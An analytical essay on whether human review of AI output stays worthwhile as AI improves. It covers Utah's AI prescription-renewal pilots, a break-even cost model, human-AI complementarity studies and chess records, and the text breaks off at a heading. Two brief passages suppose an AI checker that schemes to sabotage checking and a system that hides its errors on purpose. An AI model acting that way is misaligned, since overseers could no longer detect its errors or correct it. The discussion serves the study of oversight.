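# Does human oversight of AI survive when people no longer improve the result?

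## Why people review AI work, and the argument that the reason is fading

Human oversight of AI means that people can monitor an AI system, understand enough of what it does, and stop or correct it. Often, a person reviews what the AI produced and decides whether to let it through. Organisations pay for this because the reviewer catches mistakes that would cost more than the reviewer's time. As AI systems improve, they make fewer mistakes, and the reviewer catches fewer. What happens to oversight then depends on three things that people tend to confuse: whether the reviewer still makes the result more accurate, whether the reviewer is still attentive, and who bears the loss when nobody checks.

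### A review job in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew a prescription through an AI chatbot made by Doctronic. The chatbot asks about medical history, looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database, and either recommends a renewal or passes the patient to a doctor. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah runs a "regulatory sandbox" in which officials can waive such laws. For now a doctor reviews every renewal, but ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the company expects to fully automate renewals soon.

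Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah was designed from the start to phase out doctors' review of each renewal. According to the benefits manager Healthesystems, doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the order reaches a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Other accounts differ on the details. Medical Economics (2026) gives 250 decisions in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in the second phase and random sampling in the third. A newer Utah pilot, in which the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments by AI, also reduces review in stages. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves each prescription for 100 patients, reviews prescriptions daily after the fact for 500 more, and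 then reviews a weekly sample.

A reviewer is anyone who checks AI output. A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve or can change each AI output before it takes effect, as in Utah for as long as Doctronic's doctors approve each renewal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from a human "on the loop", who watches and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and looks at overall performance. Human oversight can therefore continue without a human in the loop. A doctor who reads a weekly sample and can shut the system down still oversees it, but that oversight comes too late for a patient who has already taken the wrong pills.

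Complementarity, also called synergy, means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Augmentation means only that a person does better with AI than without it. Suppose a doctor working alone judges 80% of renewals correctly, the AI alone 95%, and the doctor with the AI's advice 90%. This is augmentation but not complementarity, since patients would do better if the AI judged renewals alone.

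Automation complacency means monitoring a system less closely because it usually works, as when the doctor stops opening the chart after three hundred sound renewals. Automation bias means accepting a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgment, as when the doctor opens the chart, sees a worrying lab result, and approves the renewal anyway because the AI recommended it. Both can lead to rubber-stamping, which is formal approval without real examination.

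### Five reasons to keep a reviewer

An organisation may keep a reviewer because:

1. the reviewer catches errors that cost more than the review;
2. the law requires a person to decide;
3. a professional who signed off gives courts and insurers someone to hold responsible, and gives the organisation evidence that it took care;
4. customers trust the service more when a person stands behind it;
5. the organisation wants to keep control, with someone at hand who knows the work and can take over or switch the system off.

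Of the reasons for human review, only catching errors depends directly on the person adding accuracy. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) give a finer breakdown of nine roles in *Humans in the Loop*, and again only one, the corrective role, is about getting the answer right. The others include giving reasons to the people affected, protecting their dignity, slowing a process down, and preserving a human job (the "warm body" role).

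The dispute in Utah is partly about these other reasons. The American College of Physicians objects to renewals "without contemporaneous physician review and accountability". It also points out that a refill request can give a doctor a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Noticing this is useful even if the AI was right about the refill.

The remaining reasons also depend on accuracy, though indirectly. Utah waived its legal duty for a promising product. On liability, the law professor Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, considers a firm that prepares tax returns by algorithm. While human specialists are better than the algorithm, the directors may have to pay them to double-check it. Once the algorithm is better, Fagan argues, directors could meet their duty by ensuring it stays better, perhaps just by keeping the software up to date. Nobody expects an accountant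 to redo a pocket calculator's sums by hand. Customers who want a human in case of an audit can have one just for the audit, while the algorithm prepares the return.

Keeping AI under control is the strongest reason for people to keep reviewing its work once they no longer improve the result. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper on using people and AI together to check AI output, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) worry that a capable AI checker might scheme and sabotage the checking. A good accuracy record doesn't rule this out, since a scheming system would have one too.

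### When review pays

Take a single AI output. Let p be the error rate, the probability that the output is wrong, and q the detection rate, the probability that the reviewer catches an output that is wrong. An uncaught error costs L and a review costs c. Reviewers make mistakes of their own, so let f be the rate at which the reviewer wrongly overrides a correct output, and M the cost of doing so. Review pays when

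p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

The left side is the loss the reviewer can expect to prevent. The right side is the price of the review plus the expected damage from false alarms. Solving for p gives the break-even error rate, (c + f × M) / (q × L + f × M). Below that rate, review costs more than it saves.

Suppose an uncaught error costs a firm $1,000, the reviewer catches 60% of errors, a review costs $5, and the reviewer wrongly overrides 0.5% of correct outputs at $200 each. Review stops paying when p falls below about 1%. Changing one number at a time moves that point a good deal:

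| Change to the example | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| Loss per uncaught error is $10,000 | 0.1% |
| Reviewer catches 30% of errors, not 60% | 2.0% |
| Review costs 50 cents, not $5 | 0.25% |
| Reviewer wrongly overrides 6% of correct outputs, not 0.5% | 2.8% |

The $10,000 row matters most for policy. The private loss is what an uncaught error costs the organisation that deploys the AI, and the social loss is the total cost to everyone, including that organisation. If the private loss is $1,000 and the social loss is $10,000, the firm drops the reviewer once p falls below 1%, although review remains worthwhile for society until p is about 0.1%. Nobody can yet say how wide this gap is in Utah. Stanford health-policy scholar Michelle Mello finds the state's contract unclear on Doctronic's accountability if an AI renewal injures someone, according to TechTarget's *Physicians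 mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

At an error rate of 0.5%, which is inside the gap, 100,000 outputs contain 500 errors. The reviewer catches 300 of them but wrongly overrides about 500 correct outputs, so review adds more mistakes than it removes. The firm spends about $600,000, including the cost of false alarms, to save $300,000. The same spending saves society $3 million, because each error caught would have cost society fifty times as much as a false alarm. A reviewer who no longer improves accuracy can therefore still be worth keeping, provided they catch the expensive errors.

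When q is 1 and f is 0, the rule reduces to p > c / L. This reasoning predates AI and underlies the quality-control writer W. Edwards Deming's all-or-none rule for incoming parts. As SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* summarises it, the cheapest policy under certain conditions is to inspect everything or nothing. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves a similar rule for software that reads figures off documents. Review is better than acceptance when the probability that a field is correct is below 1 − r − c / L, where r is the chance that the field is still wrong after review. This is the same as the full rule, with q and f included, if a false alarm costs as much as an uncaught error. A wrong account number and a wrong postcode have different costs, so no single confidence threshold suits every field.

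A firm also does not have to treat all outputs alike. If the average error rate is 0.5%, a tenth of the outputs could be wrong 4% of the time while the rest are almost never wrong. In selective automation, the AI decides the cases where it is confident and sends the rest to people. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that when the number of reviews is limited, the cheapest policy is to send people the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each further review then saves less than the one before. If firms apply the break-even rule this way, review should shrink toward the hard cases before it disappears.

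Real review data are hard to fit into the formula. In the first five months of the Doctronic pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The doctors work for Doctronic, but if the second doctor was right each time, the AI was wrong 3% of the time and the first doctor held up about 6% of the sound renewals. In the example, an f of 6% nearly triples the break-even rate, although asking for a lab result presumably costs less than $200. We can't calculate q from these figures, because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had held up.

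### What the rule takes for granted

The rule assumes that errors are independent, that somebody knows p, and that q stays fixed.

Software repeats its mistakes. If a faulty update makes a chatbot ignore one drug interaction, it will do so for every patient who takes both drugs, so the first doctor to catch the error protects all the later patients too. The rule undervalues review in such cases, but it overvalues review when the reviewer misses the same errors that the AI makes, for example because both rely on the same outdated guideline.

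To know p, someone has to check outputs and count the errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how many checks are needed, using a model in which the reviewer chooses how long to look for an error. If an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to fix and ten hours to unwind if it escapes, checking is no longer worth the time once the error rate falls to about 0.85%. Showing with 95% confidence that a system is that good takes 352 error-free drafts, and in general the number needed is roughly three divided by the error rate. The firm in the example would need about 300 error-free checks before dropping its reviewer, while about 3,000 would be needed from society's standpoint. Both figures assume that the checks miss nothing. By the same formula, 250 flawless decisions in Utah would show only that the error rate is below about 1.2%, and Nolla's 100 would show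 only that it is below about 3%.

A wrong belief about the error rate p can itself cause harm. Lijo had an AI model check AI-written briefs against company filings, and told it that the drafter erred one-tenth as often as it really did. Compared with when it knew the true rate, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment tested one AI reviewer with costs spelled out in its prompt, and people may behave differently.

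The share of errors a reviewer catches, q, probably falls along with the AI's error rate, p. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of people's limited capacity to check AI output, notes that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. The pay needed to keep a reviewer attentive also rises as errors become rare. If q falls from 60% to 30%, the error rate at which review breaks even doubles. A better AI can therefore make review uneconomic sooner, because p falls while the break-even rate rises.

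All three assumptions are harder to defend for errors that are rare, very large or deliberately hidden. Suppose an error would cost $1 billion and occurs once in ten million outputs. The reviewer from the example would prevent an expected loss of $60 per output for about $6, so review is well worth the money. But confirming that the rate is one in ten million, rather than one in a million or one in a billion, would take about 30 million checks that find no errors, and no reviewer keeps detecting 60% of errors across millions of uneventful cases. If a system hides its errors on purpose, the checks can't be used to estimate p, and q for those errors may be close to zero.

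### The erosion argument

Jain and colleagues put the worry in a sentence: if AI alone consistently beats people and AI together, there is "little rationale for retaining humans in most decision-making loops". They call that the default trajectory. Fagan reaches a similar place from corporate law and expects oversight to erode as machines overtake people at more tasks, including the task of monitoring. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

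1. Organisations keep reviewers mainly because reviewers pay for themselves.
2. Progress in AI shrinks what reviewers add.
3. Organisations drop what does not pay.
4. Nothing else fills the gap.

If all four hold, human oversight declines as AI improves, including at levels of AI capability where society would still want it. Some writers extend this conclusion to the whole economy.

The premise that organisations keep reviewers because they are worth their cost would be doubtful if organisations commonly kept them long after measurements showed they added nothing, or hired them without expecting them to catch errors. Utah is an ambiguous case because its doctors catch errors but are also there to produce the evidence for doing without them.

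Most of the evidence so far suggests that people add less to a new model's work than they added to the old one's. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recount that experts scored 65% on a set of graduate-level science questions in late 2023, when the best model scored 39%, and that models passed the experts' range within about a year. Those scores measure how well people and models answer questions, which is a different skill from checking answers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested checking directly, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people. People with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even where their overall accuracy rose, and combining human and AI judgements added little on average over the better of the two.

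Review can remain worthwhile in two ways as AI errors become rarer. One is selective automation, where people review only the cases the AI is unsure about, which works if they still do better than the AI on those cases. The other is cheaper checking. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms, the cost of checking determines whether an AI tool can be used more than the frequency of errors does. An AI that cites its sources accurately lowers that cost, and in the example, a fifty-cent review is worth its cost until the error rate drops to 0.25%. The number of outputs can also grow faster than the value of reviewing each one falls. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if AI triples the applications reaching a regulator while better screening halves the regulator's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

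The claim that organisations drop what does not pay is an empirical one about how quickly they act and what they measure. It would count against the claim if organisations kept reviewers for years below the break-even rate with no law protecting the role, or if they couldn't tell where that rate is. Before they had results, the parties in Utah fixed the number of patients or decisions needed to advance from one phase to the next, which suggests that reviewers can also be removed while their work is still worth what it costs.

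The premise that nothing else would preserve human oversight is the easiest to test and probably the weakest. It would be false wherever a statute, court, insurer or customer required human review, as long as the reviewer did more than rubber-stamp the output. It would also be false wherever another kind of oversight kept people able to notice trouble and stop the system, such as sampling after the fact, an automated monitor that alerts a human, or a working off switch. Utah plans to replace approval of renewals with sampling. This would count against the premise only if the sample is large enough to reveal a rise in errors and whoever reads it has the authority to halt the renewals.

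## Experiments that compare people, AI, and the two together

To test whether a reviewer still makes the result more accurate, an experimenter must score the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same task. Studies that report all three scores mostly support the premise that people add less as AI gets better. But this support is less direct than the number of studies suggests, because almost none of them vary the AI while keeping the task and the people the same.

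### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (augmentation), by a Hedges' g of 0.64. But they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.23, so there was no complementarity on average.

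Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so researchers can average results measured in percent correct, minutes or quality scores. It is the difference between the two mean scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups. The raw ratio runs too high in small samples, so a small correction lowers it, by about 2% with 20 people in each group. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that people and AI together scored 2.3 points below the better of the two alone.

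People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one of the studies, people sorted photographs of birds and also tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
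|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, reviewers will overrule the AI at the wrong times once it performs the task better than they do.

These losses mostly reflect one arrangement, since in more than 95% of the systems a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three of the experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance, too few to conclude much from. The comparison also slightly understates how well the combination performs, because it uses whichever of the person or the AI scored higher, and when the two are about equally good, that higher score may just be luck.

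In October 2026, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for experiments, read them and extract the numbers. The update covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the 2024 collection. It contains 1,955 effect sizes (measured differences between two conditions) from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. In those experiments (171 effect sizes), people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers per stage. A second AI, from another company, rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors.

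The two averages don't establish a trend, although a fall from −0.23 to −0.35 is what the erosion argument would lead us to expect. Their 95% confidence intervals run from −0.39 to −0.07 and from −0.52 to −0.18, so the averages differ by only about one standard error. Excluding eight outlying experiments would change the newer average to −0.20 and remove the apparent decline.

The results also differ greatly from one experiment to another, which statisticians call heterogeneity. The usual measure, I², is the share of this variation that comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance. For the comparison with the better of the two, it was 97.7% in 2024 and 93.8% in 2026. With results this varied, the average can change simply because researchers chose different tasks. As a rough illustration, the 2024 results were 0.46 where people were stronger and −0.54 where AI was stronger.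 Mixing them gives an average of −0.23 if AI is stronger in 69% of cases and −0.35 if it is stronger in 81%. Better AI could cause such a shift, but so could researchers choosing more tasks that suit AI.

### When only the person is right

If people help on some cases and hurt on others, one remedy is to send them only the cases where they help. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 questions from nine sources that covered graduate-level science, fact-finding, long documents and the detection of deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and three to five people recruited online answered the same questions unaided. Both the model and the people stated their confidence in each answer. The study used the model's most frequent answer and the people's majority answer.

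The researchers set aside the 300 questions from one source, on which the AI was almost always right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to tune several rules for choosing between the AI's answer and the people's, and tested the rules on the other 952. The simplest rule used the AI's answer when the AI's confidence was above a threshold and the people's answer otherwise.

The AI alone got 68.9% right and the people 49.9%. The best rule for combining them got 69.3%, which is about four more correct answers in 952 than the AI alone. The experiment was far too small to detect a gain this slight, so the true gain may be zero.

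People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions. A rule that used people's answers on all of these questions and the AI's on the rest would have reached about 78% accuracy, although some of the people's correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice. The best actual rule achieved about a twentieth of this possible gain.

Confidence scores did not identify these questions because GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Even on the roughly one in ten questions where the AI was least confident, unaided people did worse than it did, getting 28.4% right compared with its 37.7%. The tuned rules therefore used the AI's answer for at least 93% of all questions.

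Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to these low-confidence questions, with brief explanations. People's accuracy rose to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. They improved by 17 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5 points where it was wrong. A reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors, so most of this improvement didn't help with review.

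The raters were not experts, and GPT-5-mini was not the strongest model available. Specialists would have corrected more of the AI's mistakes, particularly in science, but a stronger model would have made fewer mistakes to correct.

Jain and colleagues had more success on a narrower task. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web and ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. They used the level of agreement among the runs as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or less, the majority verdict of people recruited online was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

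The gain from dividing cases in this way follows from simple arithmetic. If people receive a share s of the cases, and their accuracy on those cases is h while the AI's is a, then

gain = s × (h − a)

Here s is 14.6% and h − a is 10.8 percentage points, and multiplying them gives a gain of 1.6 points. Better AI can shrink both factors, because it is unsure of fewer cases and people's lead on those cases narrows. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which somewhat inflates the measured gain, though a range of thresholds produced a gain.

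Showing people the AI's search results and the passages it had quoted, but not its verdict, raised h and brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unaided people on the sentences that the AI had got wrong. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy over the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quoted passages no longer helped them. Combining their verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3% accuracy, which was still better than the AI alone. So people's contribution can grow with practice, at least while there is room to improve.

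### Where to draw the line

Selective automation needs a rule for which cases the AI should decide alone. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) derives one from a single measured curve. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw an AI's estimate x of the probability that each statement was true. The curve, V(x), is the share of statements that people judge correctly after seeing the estimate x. Following the AI would be correct with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide alone wherever that probability exceeds V(x), and people should decide the rest.

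The researchers measured the curve in July 2024 with 1,501 participants and OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, a clear improvement on the AI. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had copied the AI, mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Professional radiologists in an earlier experiment, by contrast, did not overrate themselves but gave the AI too little weight.

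A second experiment, that September, compared several arrangements directly.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI where confident, people elsewhere without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI where confident, people elsewhere with its estimate | 74.9% |

Having a person decide every case with the AI's help was worse than using the AI alone. Dividing the cases between people and the AI was better than either, and showing people the AI's estimate then made little difference.

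In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with a newer model. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access on 5,000 of the statements and combined its estimates with the curve they had already measured. The share of statements that should go to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over letting the AI decide everything fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4.

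Of these results, this one bears most directly on the premise, because the task and the people stay the same while the AI improves. But it is a calculation, not a new experiment with people, and it assumes that people would do as well on a statement to which Sol gives 60% as on one to which GPT-4o gave 60%. Statements that are hard for Sol are probably harder for people too, so the true gain could be smaller than 0.4 points. The answer key is also a problem at this level of accuracy. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand, the key was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

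A gain of 0.4 points can still be worth paying for. People had to judge about 20 statements for each additional correct verdict with GPT-4o, and the number is about 35 with Sol. At $5 per review, the price used in the earlier break-even example, each additional correct verdict costs about $100 with GPT-4o and $175 with Sol. A newspaper that risks a libel suit would pay that much, unlike a website that labels trivia.

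### Overlapping information

Part of what people added to GPT-4o came from a search engine, which they could use and it could not, whereas Sol could search for itself. A reviewer's contribution depends on how much evidence they have that the AI lacks, not just on their accuracy.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of evidence as the largest reduction in expected loss that a decision-maker could achieve by using it. An AI adds the value of its evidence and the person's combined, minus the value of the person's alone. A human reviewer adds that same combined value, minus the value of the AI's evidence alone. A doctor who diagnoses less accurately than an AI can still improve the diagnosis by noticing that the patient looks exhausted, if nobody entered that in the record. A more accurate doctor who only rereads the record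 may add nothing.

People can also make the result worse by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a lab result makes a doctor suspect an infection, and the AI recommends antibiotics because of the same lab result. If the doctor treats the recommendation as independent evidence, she becomes too sure of the diagnosis and may dismiss signs that it is wrong. Economists call this error correlation neglect.

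Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, turn the idea into a formula for a yes-or-no decision. In their model, each party holds a number of clues, and a party's accuracy depends on how many it has and how informative they are. Suppose the AI has ten clues and the reviewer five, all equally informative, so that the AI alone is right 84.1% of the time and the reviewer alone 76.0%. The formula then gives these results for the two together:

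| Reviewer's clues that the AI also has | Overlap taken into account | Shared clues counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| None of five | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Two of five | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Four of five | 84.5% | 83.9% |
| All five | 84.1% | 82.9% |

A reviewer who is eight points less accurate than the AI can thus raise the AI's accuracy by almost five points, if all five of the reviewer's clues are new to the AI. If the AI already has all five, the reviewer cannot improve on its answer and does best to leave it unchanged. When four or more of the clues are shared, a reviewer who counts the shared ones twice makes the result less accurate than the AI's answer alone.

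In this model, a person who combines the evidence correctly never does worse than the AI alone, however good the AI becomes. But if the person keeps double-counting evidence, Amin and colleagues find that the AI alone eventually does better as it improves. Teaching reviewers to combine evidence better delays that point, as does giving them information the AI can't access, such as what they learn from a phone call to the patient.

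The evidence from real users fits part of this account. Kong and colleagues applied their model to data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points, but the researchers estimated that people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone did better than people using it, while Llama alone did about as well as people using it. People behaved much the same with both models, so the difference came from the AI, as the premise predicts. The measured harm came mostly from people trusting the AI too little, and people's evidence overlapped too little with the AI's in these data to show whether they count shared evidence twice.

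### Two results in the reviewers' favour

When a person is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment. Attorneys at the Los Angeles County Superior Court, which handles up to 30,000 such requests a year in debt collection, have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment. They then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that reports whether each requirement is met and quotes the passages it relied on.

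In one experiment, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without an AI assistant. Those who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. The assistant alone did better than unassisted students on all seven requirements. In a 2024 meta-analysis, when AI alone did better than people alone, combining the two usually produced worse results than the AI alone. But in this experiment, students with the assistant did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, by one to three points. They accepted some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

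The margins are small, and Worledge and colleagues did not show them to be statistically significant. A stronger model than GPT-4.1 would also leave the students fewer mistakes to catch. Still, review plausibly worked here because a student could check a payment date against the highlighted line in the complaint in seconds, while finding that line could mean searching through files that averaged 55 pages. The quotations probably also raise the detection rate.

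Unlike in these tasks, a scientific peer reviewer writes a list of problems instead of choosing one answer, so a weaker reviewer can help by finding a problem that a stronger one missed. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a combined measure of these three criteria, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%.

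AI and human reviewers also raised different issues. About 26% of the issues the AI reviewers raised were ones that no human reviewer raised. Two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. A journal that replaced all its human reviewers with AI models would therefore get more repetition and a narrower range of criticism, even if the average criticism were better.

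The comparison favours the AI reviewers in one respect, because Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged almost nine and could include minor points that lowered their score. The researchers also did not test a combined panel, so the value of adding a human to an AI reviewer remains unmeasured. But the AI reviewers' mistakes suggest where a human would help. Many came from a poor understanding of a subfield's usual methods or from losing track of material spread over a long paper and its supplementary files. A specialist who knows why a field runs its experiments in a certain way can strike out a wrong criticism, even if the specialist's own list of problems is weaker.

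## Chess and hurricane forecasting: two long records of a shrinking human contribution

An experiment usually compares people with one AI at one moment. Fields that recorded results for years while their machines improved can help show whether people add less as AI gets better. Chess and hurricane forecasting both have such records, and people still make the final decision in both.

### The amateurs who won in 2005

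In freestyle chess, players may use any help they like, including books, other players and chess programs (engines). According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), the format emerged separately from the "advanced chess" that Garry Kasparov introduced in 1998, in which a single player consults engines. Chess players call a human-computer team a centaur.

Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a large online freestyle tournament in 2005. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that they scored 6.5 out of 8 in the main stage, a point ahead of a field that included grandmasters with computers. Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine with 16 processors, played without human help and scored 3.5. A 32-processor Hydra with a human operator scored 4, though its team had installed that version only two days before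 the event.

Cramton and Stephen had ordinary club ratings and used three ordinary PCs. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they explain that they usually picked about three promising moves, explored them separately, and compared different engines' evaluations of each. They knew which kinds of position each engine misjudged. In the game that decided the final, they steered their opponent into an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games, and later rejected the move that nearly every engine ranked first.

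*Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* quotes Kasparov's summary that "weak human + machine + better process" beat a strong computer. Other writers turned this into a general rule. *How To Become A Centaur*, for example, states that a person with an AI beats the AI alone, without specifying when this held.

The tournament is weak support for such a rule. Hydra's unaided entry played only eight games in the main stage, and Cramton and Stephen won the final with one win and three draws. They were weak chess players, but they knew how to use engines, since Stephen had already run more than 10,000 engine games.

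### When did the teams stop winning?

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, report that human-computer teams won all eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. But if most of the entrants are teams, a team will usually win even if the people add nothing. The results of unaided machines are more informative. In the sixth tournament, in 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 participants in the preliminary stage, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It finished sixth in the final. Human-computer teams took the top four places in the final, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

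So people probably still added something in 2007, and nobody has established when they stopped. Later tournaments mixed teams and engines in ways that make their results hard to separate. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a player posting as Ozymandias found that the official database of one event had failed to mark some entrants as human-computer teams. The writer Gwern estimates in *gwern about centaurs* that the centaur era in chess "lasted barely a decade", which is plausible but is one observer's judgement rather than a match result.

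Shoresh and Loewenstein also ran a simulation in which the AI improved while the simulated person stayed the same. Maia, a program trained to imitate human moves at a strong amateur level, stood in for the person. Its partner was Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself. When the two disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. The researchers scored each team by its share of the available points against another engine, counting a draw as half a point.

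| Who chooses when Maia and Leela disagree | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (Leela plays alone) | 35% |
| Nobody (Maia plays alone) | 40% |
| A strong chess engine | 48–50% |
| A program trained on which partner does better in which positions | 54% |
| A program that can simulate how the game would continue | 80% |

These scores are for partners of about equal strength. Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions and strengthened the opponent to match. With the first, the team still did slightly better than Leela alone. With the other two, neither of the realistic managers produced any gain. The program that could simulate the rest of the game still produced a considerable gain by using the move of Maia, now the weaker partner, in a small number of important positions. The realistic managers could not identify these positions. Xu and colleagues had the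 same problem when they tried to identify the questions on which people were right and the AI was wrong.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days to choose each move, and the international federation lets them use engines. Their games are the closest thing to a continuous record of people trying to improve on a machine's moves.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship in 2022, describes how people used to improve on the engines' play. In one game he analyses in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), the engines of the time favoured a line that won a pawn. Edwards saw that the defender could block the resulting endgame and draw, so he chose a different endgame that was winning, though the win lay too many moves ahead for the engines to find. He thinks that newer engines, which evaluate positions with neural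 networks, have removed most such chances.

The results support this. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with two wins and fourteen draws, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Of the 136 games in that final, 119 were draws, and one player lost 13 of the other 17, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. For the 33rd final, which ended in August 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and ten wins, all ten awarded because one player, a former champion, had died. The players who received those wins shared the title.

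Every entrant is a person, so these draws don't compare a human-engine team with an engine alone. Some players may still find better moves than their engines. But if two good engines would draw anyway, a better move no longer changes the result. In terms of the break-even rule, the error rate has fallen so low that the reviewer's skill hardly matters.

Tani counted 1,086 entrants in one class of tournament in 2024, 6% more than the year before, although the federation could find only 15 qualified players for the 17 places in the next world final. People still play because they enjoy it, but an employer would not have that reason to keep a human reviewer.

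### How the Hurricane Center makes a forecast and marks it

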